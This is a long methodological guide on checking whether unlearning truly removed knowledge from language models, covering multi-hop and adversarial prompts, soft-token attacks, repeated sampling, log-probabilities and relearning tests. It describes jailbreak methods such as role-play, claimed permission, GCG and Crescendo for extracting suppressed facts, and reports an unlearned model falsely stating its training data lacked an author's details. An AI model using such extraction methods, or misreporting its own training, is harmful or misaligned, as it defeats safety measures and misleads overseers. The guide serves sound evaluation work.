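Such questions, often called multi-hop questions, should work well against unlearning that only makes the model less likely to write the answer, because the reply does not have to contain the forgotten move. They should work less well against RMU, since the question still names the opening, which could set off the scrambling. Both of these are expectations. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* includes a multi-hop frame among its five attacks, and *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) tests harmless questions that combine facts about a forgotten person. But neither Doshi and Stickland nor Diamant and colleagues measured how much knowledge such questions recover, so the evidence for this probe is much thinner than for translation.

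A conversation of several turns gives the model more chances to reveal what it knows. The tester might discuss the king's pawn, then the idea of defending the centre with a side pawn, and only then ask for the opening's name. Each message looks ordinary, and the model's own earlier replies become part of the text it continues from. But the tester may gradually supply the answer. In this example, the conversation already describes most of the Caro-Kann by the third message. The scorer therefore has to record the turn in which each part of the fact first appeared, and whether the tester or the model wrote it.

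### Adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts are written to get past whatever stops a model from answering. Some ask the model to play a role, some claim that the user has permission, and others present the answer as text for the model to complete. A tester can write them by hand or have a second model write them, try them and revise the ones that fail. A program with access to the model's weights can also calculate which changes to a piece of text would make the desired answer more likely, and use them to build a prompt that may look like nonsense to a person.

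Diamant and colleagues compared these approaches on the WMDP questions. They tested five unlearning methods: RMU, NPO, ELM, SimNPO (NPO without the reference model) and OrthoGrad, which adjusts gradient ascent to avoid disturbing other knowledge. They ran three attacks on each model. GCG calculates its strings from the model's weights, while DIA and Crescendo, which works over several turns, need only text. Their main score, Max-JB, is the model's highest accuracy under any of the three attacks. The table shows some of the biology results.

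| Model and method | Plain question | Better text-only attack | Attack using the weights | Before unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25% | 26% | 28% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26% | 25% | 60% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 27% | 25% | 62% | 69% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 27% | 54% | 49% | 66% |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 46% | 34% | 41% | 66% |

The three Llama models look equally ignorant on plain questions, but the attack that used the weights showed large differences between them. That attack raised accuracy by more than ten points in seven of the ten biology combinations. A text-only attack did so in one, the Zephyr model with ELM. Someone who could only use a developer's service would have judged most of these models ignorant, including two from which an attacker with the weights recovered most of the biology knowledge.

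Max-JB sensibly takes the best result over several prompt types, since a real attacker would also keep what worked, but it leaves out the plain question. In the last row, Zephyr with SimNPO did better when simply asked than under any attack, so its Max-JB of 41% understates what a user can get. Llama with RMU may resist attacks because it has lost the ability to answer biology questions of any kind. RMU lowered its score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 60% to 40%, and it got only 26 of 100 harmless questions close to the hazardous biology right, all of which the original model had answered correctly.

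### What the 84.3% figure measures

A study by Microsoft Research and the University of Massachusetts Amherst reached a much more alarming number. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported it as recovery "in up to 84.3% of tests". The paper dates from August, and the researchers presented it on Microsoft's research blog in November 2026, in a post called *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

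In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on TOFU, a collection of facts about 200 invented authors. They then made it unlearn two of those authors, covered by 40 questions, using each of four methods separately: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO adds a reward for plausible substitute answers. A second model wrote adversarial prompts of eight types and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any reply above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

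Eight prompt types and 40 questions make 320 replies for each method. For RMU, the worst of the four methods, 84.3% of replies scored above 0.2. The share was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO and 75.3% for AltPO. It was 87.5% for the model before unlearning, so on this measure unlearning had achieved little.

Success rates varied by prompt type. Asking the model directly for a full factual answer worked in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases, depending on the unlearning method. Completion prompts worked in 95% of cases with RMU but only 72.5% with NPO. The type labelled multiple choice did worst, with 45% to 50% for three methods and 70% for RMU. Gupta and colleagues suggest that constraining the answer makes the knowledge harder to recover. But the label may be misleading, because the example they print asks for a summary of possible answers and offers no options.

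A model unlearned with SimNPO still gave one invented author's birthplace word for word when the prompt claimed an academic purpose, although it had scored 0.999 out of 1 on Forget Quality. This standard test measures how closely a model's behavior on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model never trained on them.

The 84.3% does not mean that the model answered correctly 84.3% of the time. A human reader checked ten replies and disagreed with the judge on three. One correct reply scored 0.190 and missed the threshold, and two wrong ones passed. One of the wrong replies gave an author's parents the wrong professions but scored 0.739, probably because it contained 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in the same order. Over all 1,280 replies, the judge's scores correlated at 0.924 with a measure of word overlap. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but a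 model that had never heard of the authors could earn points by answering in the expected sentence pattern.

Gupta and colleagues report no attack score for a model that was never trained on the forgotten data, although the Forget Quality metric already requires such a model for comparison. Without that score, readers can't tell how far 84.3% is above what a model without the knowledge would score.

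Translation gave the opposite result to Doshi and Stickland's. Only 2.95% of replies to plain questions in seven languages scored above the word-overlap threshold of 0.3. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the test compared Hindi replies directly with English reference answers, even a correct reply would share almost no words with them. The two studies also used different facts and methods, so the low figure is weak evidence that translated questions fail to recover knowledge.

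RMU, too, was the most resistant method on Llama in one study and the least resistant in the other. Differences in scoring may explain some of this, and so may differences in the facts tested. The TOFU facts came from a recent round of fine-tuning, whereas WMDP covers material that models were trained on throughout pretraining. RMU also had the lowest Forget Quality (0.765) of the four methods Gupta and colleagues tested, so it may have been poorly suited to that task. Neither result establishes how a given method would perform in a much larger closed model.

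### Right answers that prove nothing

Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that testers got restricted biology information from the closed models ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Such an answer shows retained knowledge only if no search tool supplied it, since a model can repeat information from a web page that it never learned in training. An answer that came from a search still matters for safety because a user received it. But it shows a weakness in the service's safeguards, and the model's weights may still lack the knowledge, as the developer claims.

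Guessing also causes errors, and the problem grows with every form the tester adds. If a model guesses on a four-option question asked in five forms, the chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, assuming the guesses are independent. Counting a fact as recovered after a single success would therefore credit a model with knowledge it doesn't have. Diamant and colleagues avoid most of this problem by first calculating each attack's accuracy over all the questions and then taking the maximum. The section on repeated sampling covers many tries at one prompt.

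The prompt may also contain the answer. Diamant and colleagues tried PAIR, a method in which one model writes and refines prompts for another, and found that the first model sometimes put the correct fact in the prompt's introduction. They could detect this by checking whether a reply repeated something from the prompt, but indirect hints were harder to detect, so they dropped PAIR from the final results. A riddle about "the defence with the little pawn step beside the queen" also hints at the answer, as does any false statement that rules out some of the options.

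A capable model can also work out an answer by reasoning or by eliminating absurd options, so names and conventions make more reliable test material. Poorly written questions can likewise make a model seem to know something it doesn't. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate 100 harmless biology questions that were meant to require expert knowledge. The original Llama model answered all of them correctly, compared with 69% on WMDP, possibly because the wording gave the answers away.

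### Soft tokens and other optimized prompts

A language model turns every token into a list of numbers before it computes anything. Someone with the weights can skip the text and feed in soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that match no word. In a soft-token attack, a program adjusts these numbers step by step until the model produces a chosen target text.

Researchers reported in 2025 that soft-token attacks can draw out text the model never learned. The program uses the target answer to adjust the numbers in the soft tokens, so the answer can enter the model through the input. In a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, ten soft tokens contain 40,960 adjustable values, while picking one of Black's twenty legal replies to the king's pawn takes less than five bits of information. A soft-token attack could presumably make the model give the expected reply even in an opening invented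 after it was trained.

Outsiders can't send soft tokens to a service that accepts only text, but the lesson still applies when they read claims about recovery or search for prompts automatically. Any search that keeps the prompts whose replies come closest to the correct answer passes a little of that answer into the prompt. Retrying until the judge accepts a reply also counts lucky guesses as successes. One remedy is to develop the prompt on thirty of the openings and test it on the other thirty, because a single prompt that works on openings it was not tuned for can't contain their answers.

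### Telling refusal from ignorance

The tester needs at least five labels for replies: correct, wrong, refusal, a statement that the model doesn't know, and unusable text. A single accuracy figure lumps the last four together. It helps to report the share of questions answered separately from the accuracy of those answers, as can be done with Doshi and Stickland's figures, and to keep "I don't know" apart from "I can't help with that".

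A model's statements about what it knows or was trained on can't be taken at face value. One NPO model in the Microsoft and Massachusetts study replied that its training data contained no details about an invented author. That was false, regardless of what the model could still recall, because it had been trained on twenty questions about that author. A developer can train a model to claim ignorance as easily as to refuse. An "I don't know" is most useful when the tester can compare it with how often the model says the same about things it cannot possibly know.

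Wrong answers can also come from a breakdown that reveals little about what the model knows. When the prompt included examples, several of Diamant and colleagues' models scored exactly 25% on the 100 harmless biology questions, and one Llama model scored 24.67% on the hazardous ones with three different sets of examples. Identical scores like these suggest that a model gave the same letter every time. Shuffling the options and counting how often the model picks each letter will show whether this happened.

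For free-text answers, the tester should decide in advance which words state the fact. In the example of the author's parents, those are the two professions, and a reply that gets both wrong should score zero even if the rest of its sentence matches the reference answer. If a model grades the answers, a person should also grade a random sample of them without seeing the model's scores.

### Facts it never saw, and the version before

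Two comparisons make the scores usable as evidence. In the first, the tester uses exactly the same prompts with facts the model can't have seen, such as invented openings or real events from after its training data ends. These facts should match the original ones in type, length and difficulty. Any success on them comes from guessing, hints in the prompt or generous scoring.

The second comparison sends the same prompts to an older version from before the claimed removal. If the older version also fails a riddle about the Caro-Kann, the riddle is a bad question. Yu and colleagues test both the original model and one trained only on the data it was meant to keep. Developers will rarely give an outsider a model of the latter kind. Older versions of closed models are easier to get until the developer retires them, but they differ from the new one in many other ways, so a drop in score may not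 come from unlearning.

If *t* is the tested model's score, *o* the older version's and *c* the score on facts the model never saw, then the share of the older version's knowledge that a prompt recovers is roughly

recovered share = (t − c) / (o − c)

The NPO model scored 72.8%, down from 87.5% before unlearning. If an ignorant model would score zero, the NPO model kept 83% of its original margin over an ignorant model. If the judge were generous enough to give an ignorant model 50%, that share would be 61%, and at 70% it would be 16%. Measuring an ignorant model's score, the missing control, could therefore change the conclusion about NPO.

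### One opening in five forms

In an invented example, a developer says a model has lost its knowledge of chess openings. The tester turns off search and makes up an opening, the "Harrow Defence", with the same first move as the Caro-Kann so that a lucky guess is equally likely for both. The model replies once to each form of the question and earns one point for each correct reply.

| Form (invented results) | Tested model, Caro-Kann | Older version, Caro-Kann | Tested model, Harrow Defence |
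|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Refusal (0) | Correct (1) | Refusal (0) |
| The same question in German | "I don't know" (0) | Correct (1) | "I don't know" (0) |
| Four moves to choose from, plus "I don't know" | Correct (1) | Correct (1) | Correct (1) |
| Plain question after a paragraph about chess clubs | Wrong (0) | Correct (1) | Wrong (0) |
| Where can Black's queenside knight go next? | Correct (1) | Correct (1) | Wrong (0) |
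| Total | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The older version answered all five questions correctly, so they are answerable. The model refused some of them because of their subject, since it also refused to discuss the Harrow Defence, an opening that doesn't exist. Its correct multiple-choice answer isn't evidence that it knows the real opening, because it picked the same move for the Harrow Defence. The only remaining evidence is the knight question, which the model answered correctly for the real opening and incorrectly for the invented one. That question didn't mention the pawn move.

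One correct reply could be luck, so the tester writes a similar indirect question for each of the sixty openings and for sixty invented ones. Suppose the tested model gets 41 of the real openings and 9 of the invented ones right, and the older version gets 57 of the real ones right. The recovered share is (41 − 9) / (57 − 9), or two-thirds. The developer could fairly say that its model refuses direct questions about openings, but not that the model has lost its knowledge of them.

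## Repeated sampling and answer probabilities

A tester who sends each question once sees only one of the many replies the model could have given. The service normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a fact the model supposedly lost may appear only in unlikely replies.

Suppose a tester describes the first moves of the Caro-Kann and asks a model to name the opening. The model usually names a different opening, but it writes "Caro-Kann" in one reply out of five hundred. Many researchers test unlearned models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so would never show that name. A model is very unlikely to guess the name, so even one appearance is good evidence that the model still knows it.

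If each reply has a probability *p* of containing the name, and the tester collects *n* independent replies, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 0.2%, ten replies have about a 2% chance of including the name, and 1,000 replies have a chance of about 86%.

A rare reply may still be complete, because the first piece of an answer makes the rest more likely. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 replies to a question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. The model was supposed to have forgotten the price, £45.50. After the pound sign, it gave the digit 4 an average probability of 18%. Once it had written the 4, it gave the 5 an average probability of 64%, and the later digits were even more likely. These averages come from just two replies, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is.

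### What a run of failures shows

If all *n* replies fail, *p* is probably small but need not be zero. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would have only a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n independent replies gives the right answer, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 replies. A tester who gets 300 wrong names therefore can't rule out that the model gives the right one once in 500 replies.

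When some replies succeed, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range for *p*. With *s* successes in *n* replies, the 95% interval runs

from B(0.025; s, n − s + 1) to B(0.975; s + 1, n − s)

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution, a function found in most spreadsheet programs. With no successes, the lower limit is zero. Two appearances of "Caro-Kann" in 1,000 replies give an interval from about 0.02% to 0.7%. The bound for a run of failures is the one-sided version, which puts the whole 5% on the upper side.

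These figures apply only to the prompts the tester used. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out the same limit in standard benchmarks. In *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cheng, Huang and Wang proposed sampling many similar questions as well as many replies. The bound then covers that whole collection of wordings, but not a wording unlike any of them.

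The bound also depends on the temperature. At temperature *T*, the service raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model has two candidates for the next token, with probabilities of 99.8% and 0.2%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the second appear about once in 250,000 replies instead of once in 500.

Top_p can remove a token altogether. At a top_p of 0.98, the service drops the least likely tokens, which together make up about 2% of the probability. If "Caro-Kann" begins with one of these, no number of replies will produce it. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that OpenAI had fixed top_p at 0.98 for earlier models in the GPT-5 series. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top_p mattered more than temperature in their tests. With top_p at 0.2, extra replies exposed almost nothing more on one benchmark,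 even at a temperature of 1. But with top_p at 1.0, leaks appeared even at a temperature of 0.2.

A bound is valid for one version of the model, so the tester should finish sampling before the developer replaces it. The replies must also be independent. If a service stored its first reply and sent it back 300 times, the tester would have only one sample. The tester should ask each question in a new conversation. If every reply is identical, including punctuation, the tester should suspect a stored reply or a temperature near zero. Blocked requests shouldn't count towards *n*, because the model may never have answered them.

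### Experiments that sampled hundreds of replies

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied bounds of this kind to unlearned models, including a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. For each question, Scholten and colleagues collected 1,024 replies at a top_p of 0.9 and counted a reply as a leak if it contained that question's keyword.

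Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books. But for 38% of the questions, the 99% confidence upper bound on the leak probability was above 10%. With 1,024 replies, the bound exceeds 10% only if roughly 80 or more of them leak, so the model gave the keyword in about 8% or more of its replies to those questions. Scholten and colleagues don't report how often a model that had never read the books would produce the same keywords, some of which may be easy to guess.

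They also offer a bound for graded scores, such as the share of the reference answer that a reply contains. It is the fraction of replies scoring above a chosen threshold plus √(ln(1/α) / 2n), where n is the number of replies and α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,024 replies and α at 1%, the added term is 4.7 percentage points, so the bound on the leak rate is 4.7% even when no reply leaks. If each reply is simply marked right or wrong, the bound for the same run is 0.45%. Yes-or-no scoring, where possible, is therefore better for detecting rare leaks.

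Reisizadeh and colleagues asked a slightly different question, which is how much a user who tries *k* times can expect to get. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* replies. They collect *n* = 200 replies to each question and average over every possible group of *k*. If *c* of the replies leak the answer and the scoring is yes or no, this gives

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

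where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Large values of *k* magnify small counts. With two leaks among the 200 replies, leak@128 is 87%, and with one it is 64%.

Their main experiment used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and 400 questions about twenty of the invented authors in TOFU. They used a classifier to check whether each reply implied the reference answer. The table shows results at a temperature and top_p of 1.0. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term, BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE is a method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose.

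| Model | 1 reply | Best of 16 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the twenty authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. NPO rose from 20.6% to 74.5%, but the model that never saw the authors also reached 62.2%, because a few of its 200 guesses about an author's genre or birthplace will be right. On a scale where the never-taught model is 0% and the original model is 100%, NPO kept about 31% of the knowledge at one reply and 47% at 128. This is evidence that NPO left some knowledge in place, but much less than the 74.5% suggests.

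RULE's 4.1%, by contrast, is suspiciously low. RULE samples the model's own replies, adds those that leak to the forget set and unlearns again, so it trains the model against the same test used to evaluate it. A rate so far below an ignorant model's suggests that the model has learned to avoid the right answers or no longer answers normally on the subject. A tester can check for this by sampling answers about invented facts of the same type and comparing the rates.

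Averages can hide these leaks. NPO's average leak rate rose only from 19.0% with greedy decoding to 20.5% with sampling, because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. On the questions the model had got wrong under greedy decoding, the rate rose from 0% to 10.7% with sampling, while on the questions it had got right, the rate fell from 100% to 62.4%.

A model sampled many times can guess an answer it never learned. One news question asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. The answer is 669, and the best of 64 replies from a model never trained on the news article contained that number, which is a natural guess because it is close to the old one.

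Multiple-choice questions are even worse for this test. A model that guesses among four letters has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 tries. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that an RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions rose with *k*, but that rise could also come from guessing. They also had the model write free answers, and a second model found more leaks in those answers at high randomness, but they had no model that was never taught the WMDP material for comparison. The NPO model stayed at 26% at all settings, and when given an "I don't know" option, it chose that in over 90% of cases. With lettered answers, the tester should check whether the right letter comes up more often than it would by chance.

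A developer can also defeat sampling without removing any knowledge. Scholten and colleagues added a term to NPO that makes the model's answers to forget-set questions less varied, and a rule that sets the temperature to zero whenever the model is confident. Leaks fell because the model gave much the same reply each time. An outsider who collects 1,000 nearly identical replies learns little about what the weights contain.

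Researchers still use and extend these methods. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) includes leak@k among its tests, alongside relearning and jailbreaks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies harmful replies in general, some of which appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. It describes a method that needs 5% as many samples as plain repetition. If some leaks are that rare, a test with 300 replies will usually miss them.

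### Comparing the probabilities of whole answers

Sampling estimates an output's probability by counting how often it appears, but some probabilities can be calculated directly if the service reports log-probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses both methods. When the dangerous output is one specific text, its probability can be calculated from the log-probabilities. When the test is whether a keyword appears anywhere in the reply, the paper uses 100 samples per query, or 500 when successes are rare.

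The log-probability of an answer made of several tokens is the sum over its tokens, each calculated after the ones before it:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

This allows a comparison that doesn't depend on which letter the model picks. Suppose the model answers "A" to every four-option question about chess openings and scores 25%, the same as guessing. The tester drops the letters and compares how likely the model is to write each move after "In the Caro-Kann, Black's first move is", where the correct move is written c6. The tester then does the same with the invented Harrow Defence, whose name should give the model no information about the move.

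| Answer (invented figures) | Probability of the letter | Probability after "Caro-Kann" | Probability after "Harrow Defence" | Change in natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: e5 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.69 |
| B: c5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.69 |
| C: c6 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | +1.39 |
| D: e6 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.69 |

The model chooses A, but it gives the correct move the highest probability of the four when the letters are removed. That lead is small and could reflect how often each move appears in chess writing. The last column corrects for this. The name "Caro-Kann" makes c6 four times as likely and halves the probability of every other move, so the model must connect the name with c6.

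One such result could be luck. Over 60 openings, if the model lacks the knowledge, the right answer should gain most from the real name in about 15. Chance alone would produce 25 or more about 0.3% of the time. The section on weights and activations describes a study that relied on answer probabilities and covered 23 saved model versions.

Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. To correct for this, the tester can choose answers of equal length, or compare each answer's probability after the real opening with its own probability after the invented one. After NPO, the right answer may instead lose more probability than the others, and a consistent loss across many openings is also evidence of knowledge.

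### Which services report log-probabilities

Closed services don't usually let testers look up the probability of any text they choose. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), which announced token scores for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform, describes scores for the token the model chose and its top alternatives. This is enough for a one-token answer near the top of the list. For a longer answer, the tester has to get the model to write the earlier tokens first, or be allowed to supply them. An answer missing from a list of twenty alternatives must be less likely than the twentieth, but its exact probability is unknown.

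Google has since withdrawn log-probabilities from its newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer posting as J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A reply on Google's forum, apparently from staff, said this was working as intended for all 3.X models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that requests that had worked until that day began to fail. Where Google did offer log-probabilities, quotas could make them useless for testing. One user in *Get logprobs at output token level* hit the daily limit after three calls.

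OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't report log-probabilities, but some of its predecessors did in early 2026. In forum users' tests, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned them if the request switched reasoning off. GPT-5.1 listed up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2 produced server errors when asked for two or more. GPT-5.4 produced the same errors at first but later accepted a request for twenty. According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, the list came back empty when the user also required a fixed data format for the reply. Another user, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, said OpenAI had been masking the values of tokens outside the twenty most likely. These are customers' observations, so the tester should repeat the tests on the exact version being assessed.

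Anthropic's interface for OpenAI-style requests returns no log-probabilities. An outsider testing the newest models from any of the three companies therefore has to estimate probabilities by counting replies. If the true probability is 20%, a thousand replies give an estimate accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. According to its 2025 documentation, Anthropic's interface allows only one reply per request, so a thousand replies require a thousand requests.

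### Choosing the numbers before the test

The tester should decide on the prompts, the scoring rule, the number of replies and the threshold for success before sending anything. If a model without the knowledge is right 1% of the time, 300 tries will include at least one right answer about 95% of the time, so sampling until a right answer appears doesn't show that the model has the knowledge. For the same reason, questions about invented facts need as many replies as questions about real ones.

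The number of replies follows from the smallest leak rate *p* that the tester wants to detect. For a 95% chance of at least one success,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p. How small *p* should be depends on the claim. A user who can't tell the right answer from 499 wrong ones gains little from a rate of one in 500, but a user who can check each answer in a chess book gains the fact. For a claim of removal, even that rate matters if a model that was never taught the fact wouldn't reach it.

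Testing many facts requires a correction for false alarms. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of sixty openings, about three will look known by luck even if the model knows none of them, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 95% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each opening must pass at 0.083%. Suppose the model gives the right answer 12 times in 1,000 for a real opening and twice in 1,000 for its invented partner. If the true rates are equal, a gap at least that large in that direction has about a 0.6% chance. That would be convincing if the tester had chosen this one opening in advance, but not if it was picked for having the largest gap of the sixty, because 0.6% is above the 0.083% threshold.

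Upper bounds need the same correction. To state with 95% confidence that none of the sixty openings leaks at a given rate or above, the tester replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/60:

| Leak rate to rule out | Replies for one opening | Replies for each of sixty openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 706 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 3,542 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 70,900 |

Ruling out a 1% leak rate for each of the sixty openings takes about 42,000 requests, all of which must fail. A tester with less money can pool the results across openings. Fifty failed replies for each opening, 3,000 in all, put the average leak rate below about 0.1%. But fifty failed replies can't exclude a rate of nearly 6% for any one opening, so the model could still name the Caro-Kann once in twenty tries.

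## Relearning tests

A relearning test, unlike prompting or repeated sampling, changes the model's weights. The tester trains the model a little and measures how much of the supposedly lost knowledge comes back. Unlearning is a short round of training after a very long one. If it only hid the model's knowledge of the Caro-Kann, a chess opening, another short round may undo the unlearning, and the knowledge should return after a few dozen examples. If the knowledge is gone, the model should learn the opening no faster than a baseline model that was never taught it.

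A relearning test requires the tester to train the model. Almost all the published evidence comes from researchers working with open-weight models, which they could train as they liked. An outsider testing a closed model has to rely on hosted fine-tuning, which has its own limits.

### Training on the facts under test

The simplest version measures relearning time. The tester fine-tunes the model on the forget set and counts the training steps until it answers questions about that set correctly again. But the training examples contain the answers. If a tester trains a model on sixty chess openings and then asks about the same sixty, any working model will eventually get them right, even one with no prior knowledge of chess.

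In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out two more weaknesses of relearning tests. First, the never-taught model needed for comparison is hard to get because pretraining is expensive. Second, some researchers have developed training methods that make later fine-tuning slower or harder, so a model trained this way could take a long time to relearn openings that were in its weights all along.

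### Held-out facts

Deeb and Roger got around the first problem by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others. They start from a strict definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the finished weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training, from those the developer would have got had the true answer been 1949. In the notation of information theory, with *Y* for the answer, *θ* for the weights before unlearning and *U* for the unlearning procedure,

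I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

The tester first collects facts that the model knew before unlearning and that are independent, meaning that learning all but one doesn't help in guessing the last. The tester splits these at random into training facts and held-out facts, and the developer's unlearning has to cover both groups. The tester then fine-tunes the unlearned model on only the training facts and asks it about the held-out facts. The fine-tuning data doesn't contain those answers, so if the model now gives them, they must have come from its weights.

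The attack works if the same mechanism suppresses all the facts. Retraining the model to answer questions about the Caro-Kann may remove a general tendency to fail on chess openings, so that it can also answer questions about openings the tester never mentioned.

Deeb and Roger tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts:

- major events of the twentieth century and their years;
- questions from MMLU, the broad exam, sorted into categories with little in common;
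- a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped or tested skills;
- invented people with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model.

They split each set into five groups of 157 questions, retrained the model on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that a model could not pass by losing the knowledge in only one format.

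They tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. RMU and gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts a good deal, and the wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining, accuracy on the held-out facts came back close to its original level with all three. To put a number on this they used the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

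Every recovery rate was above 88% for models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other tasks during unlearning. Deeb and Roger summarize this as recovering 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. Strictly, the rate is relative to the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This is a fairer comparison because practice with the question format can help even a model that has forgotten nothing.

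The recovery rate makes unlearning look a little worse than it is, because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 62%. Corrected for guessing, it has recovered about 81% of what the original knew. A model that knows nothing would have a recovery rate of 36%, since it would guess a quarter of the answers correctly. The conclusion still holds, but a recovery rate of 40% does not mean that two-fifths of the knowledge came back.

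Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Retraining still restored much of its accuracy on the years it was supposed to forget, so the unlearning had ruined the model's usefulness before it removed the facts.

The researchers also checked that the test detects hidden knowledge known to be present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training one set of its layers, then "unlearned" them by changing only the other layers, so the weights that held the birthdays stayed the same. Retraining recovered birthdays that were not in the retraining data.

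A reviewer noticed that the first version of the invented birthday data listed some names more than once with different birthdays. When the researchers fixed this and reran the unlearning tests, retraining no longer recovered anything, so unlearning appears to have removed those facts. The results for the other three sets stayed the same. The difference is probably because the model had learned the birthdays in a brief round of fine-tuning and everything else in pretraining. This is only one dataset, but it is a reason to distrust good unlearning results on TOFU, where the model also learns about the invented authors through fine-tuning. The hazardous knowledge that developers claim to have removed from commercial models usually comes from pretraining.

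### A worked example with a never-taught baseline

Suppose a developer says that a model has lost the founding years of 500 chess clubs. The tester writes a four-option question about each club, retrains the model on 400 of the questions and holds out the other 100. The tester does the same with the version from before unlearning and with a baseline model whose training data never mentioned any of the clubs.

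| Model (invented results) | Held-out clubs, before retraining | Held-out clubs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Version before unlearning | 73% | 75% |
| Tested model | 27% | 66% |
| Never-taught baseline | 25% | 29% |

Before retraining, the tested model is hard to tell from one that never knew the clubs. After it, Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is 66/75, or 88%. The baseline has also improved, from 25% to 29%. It can't have learned the founding years of clubs that it has never seen, but it may have noticed that few clubs opened during the world wars and ruled out some options. The tester should therefore calculate the recovered share as for prompts, with the baseline's score in place of the score on invented facts:

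recovered share = (66 − 29) / (75 − 29) = 80%

The correction changes little here because the model recovered so much. It matters far more when recovery is weak. If the tested model had reached only 34%, its recovery rate would be 45%, but the recovered share would be only 11%. Even that 11% may be due to chance. With 100 held-out questions, a tested model that knew no more than the baseline would still score at least five points higher in about 22% of tests. The tester could retrain five times from the same starting point, holding out a different hundred clubs each time, so that all 500 are scored. A five-point lead would then occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

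If the tester had instead trained on all 500 clubs and asked about the same 500, all three models would have ended up near 100%. They would have differed only in how fast they learned, and the tester would have needed the baseline even more to interpret that difference.

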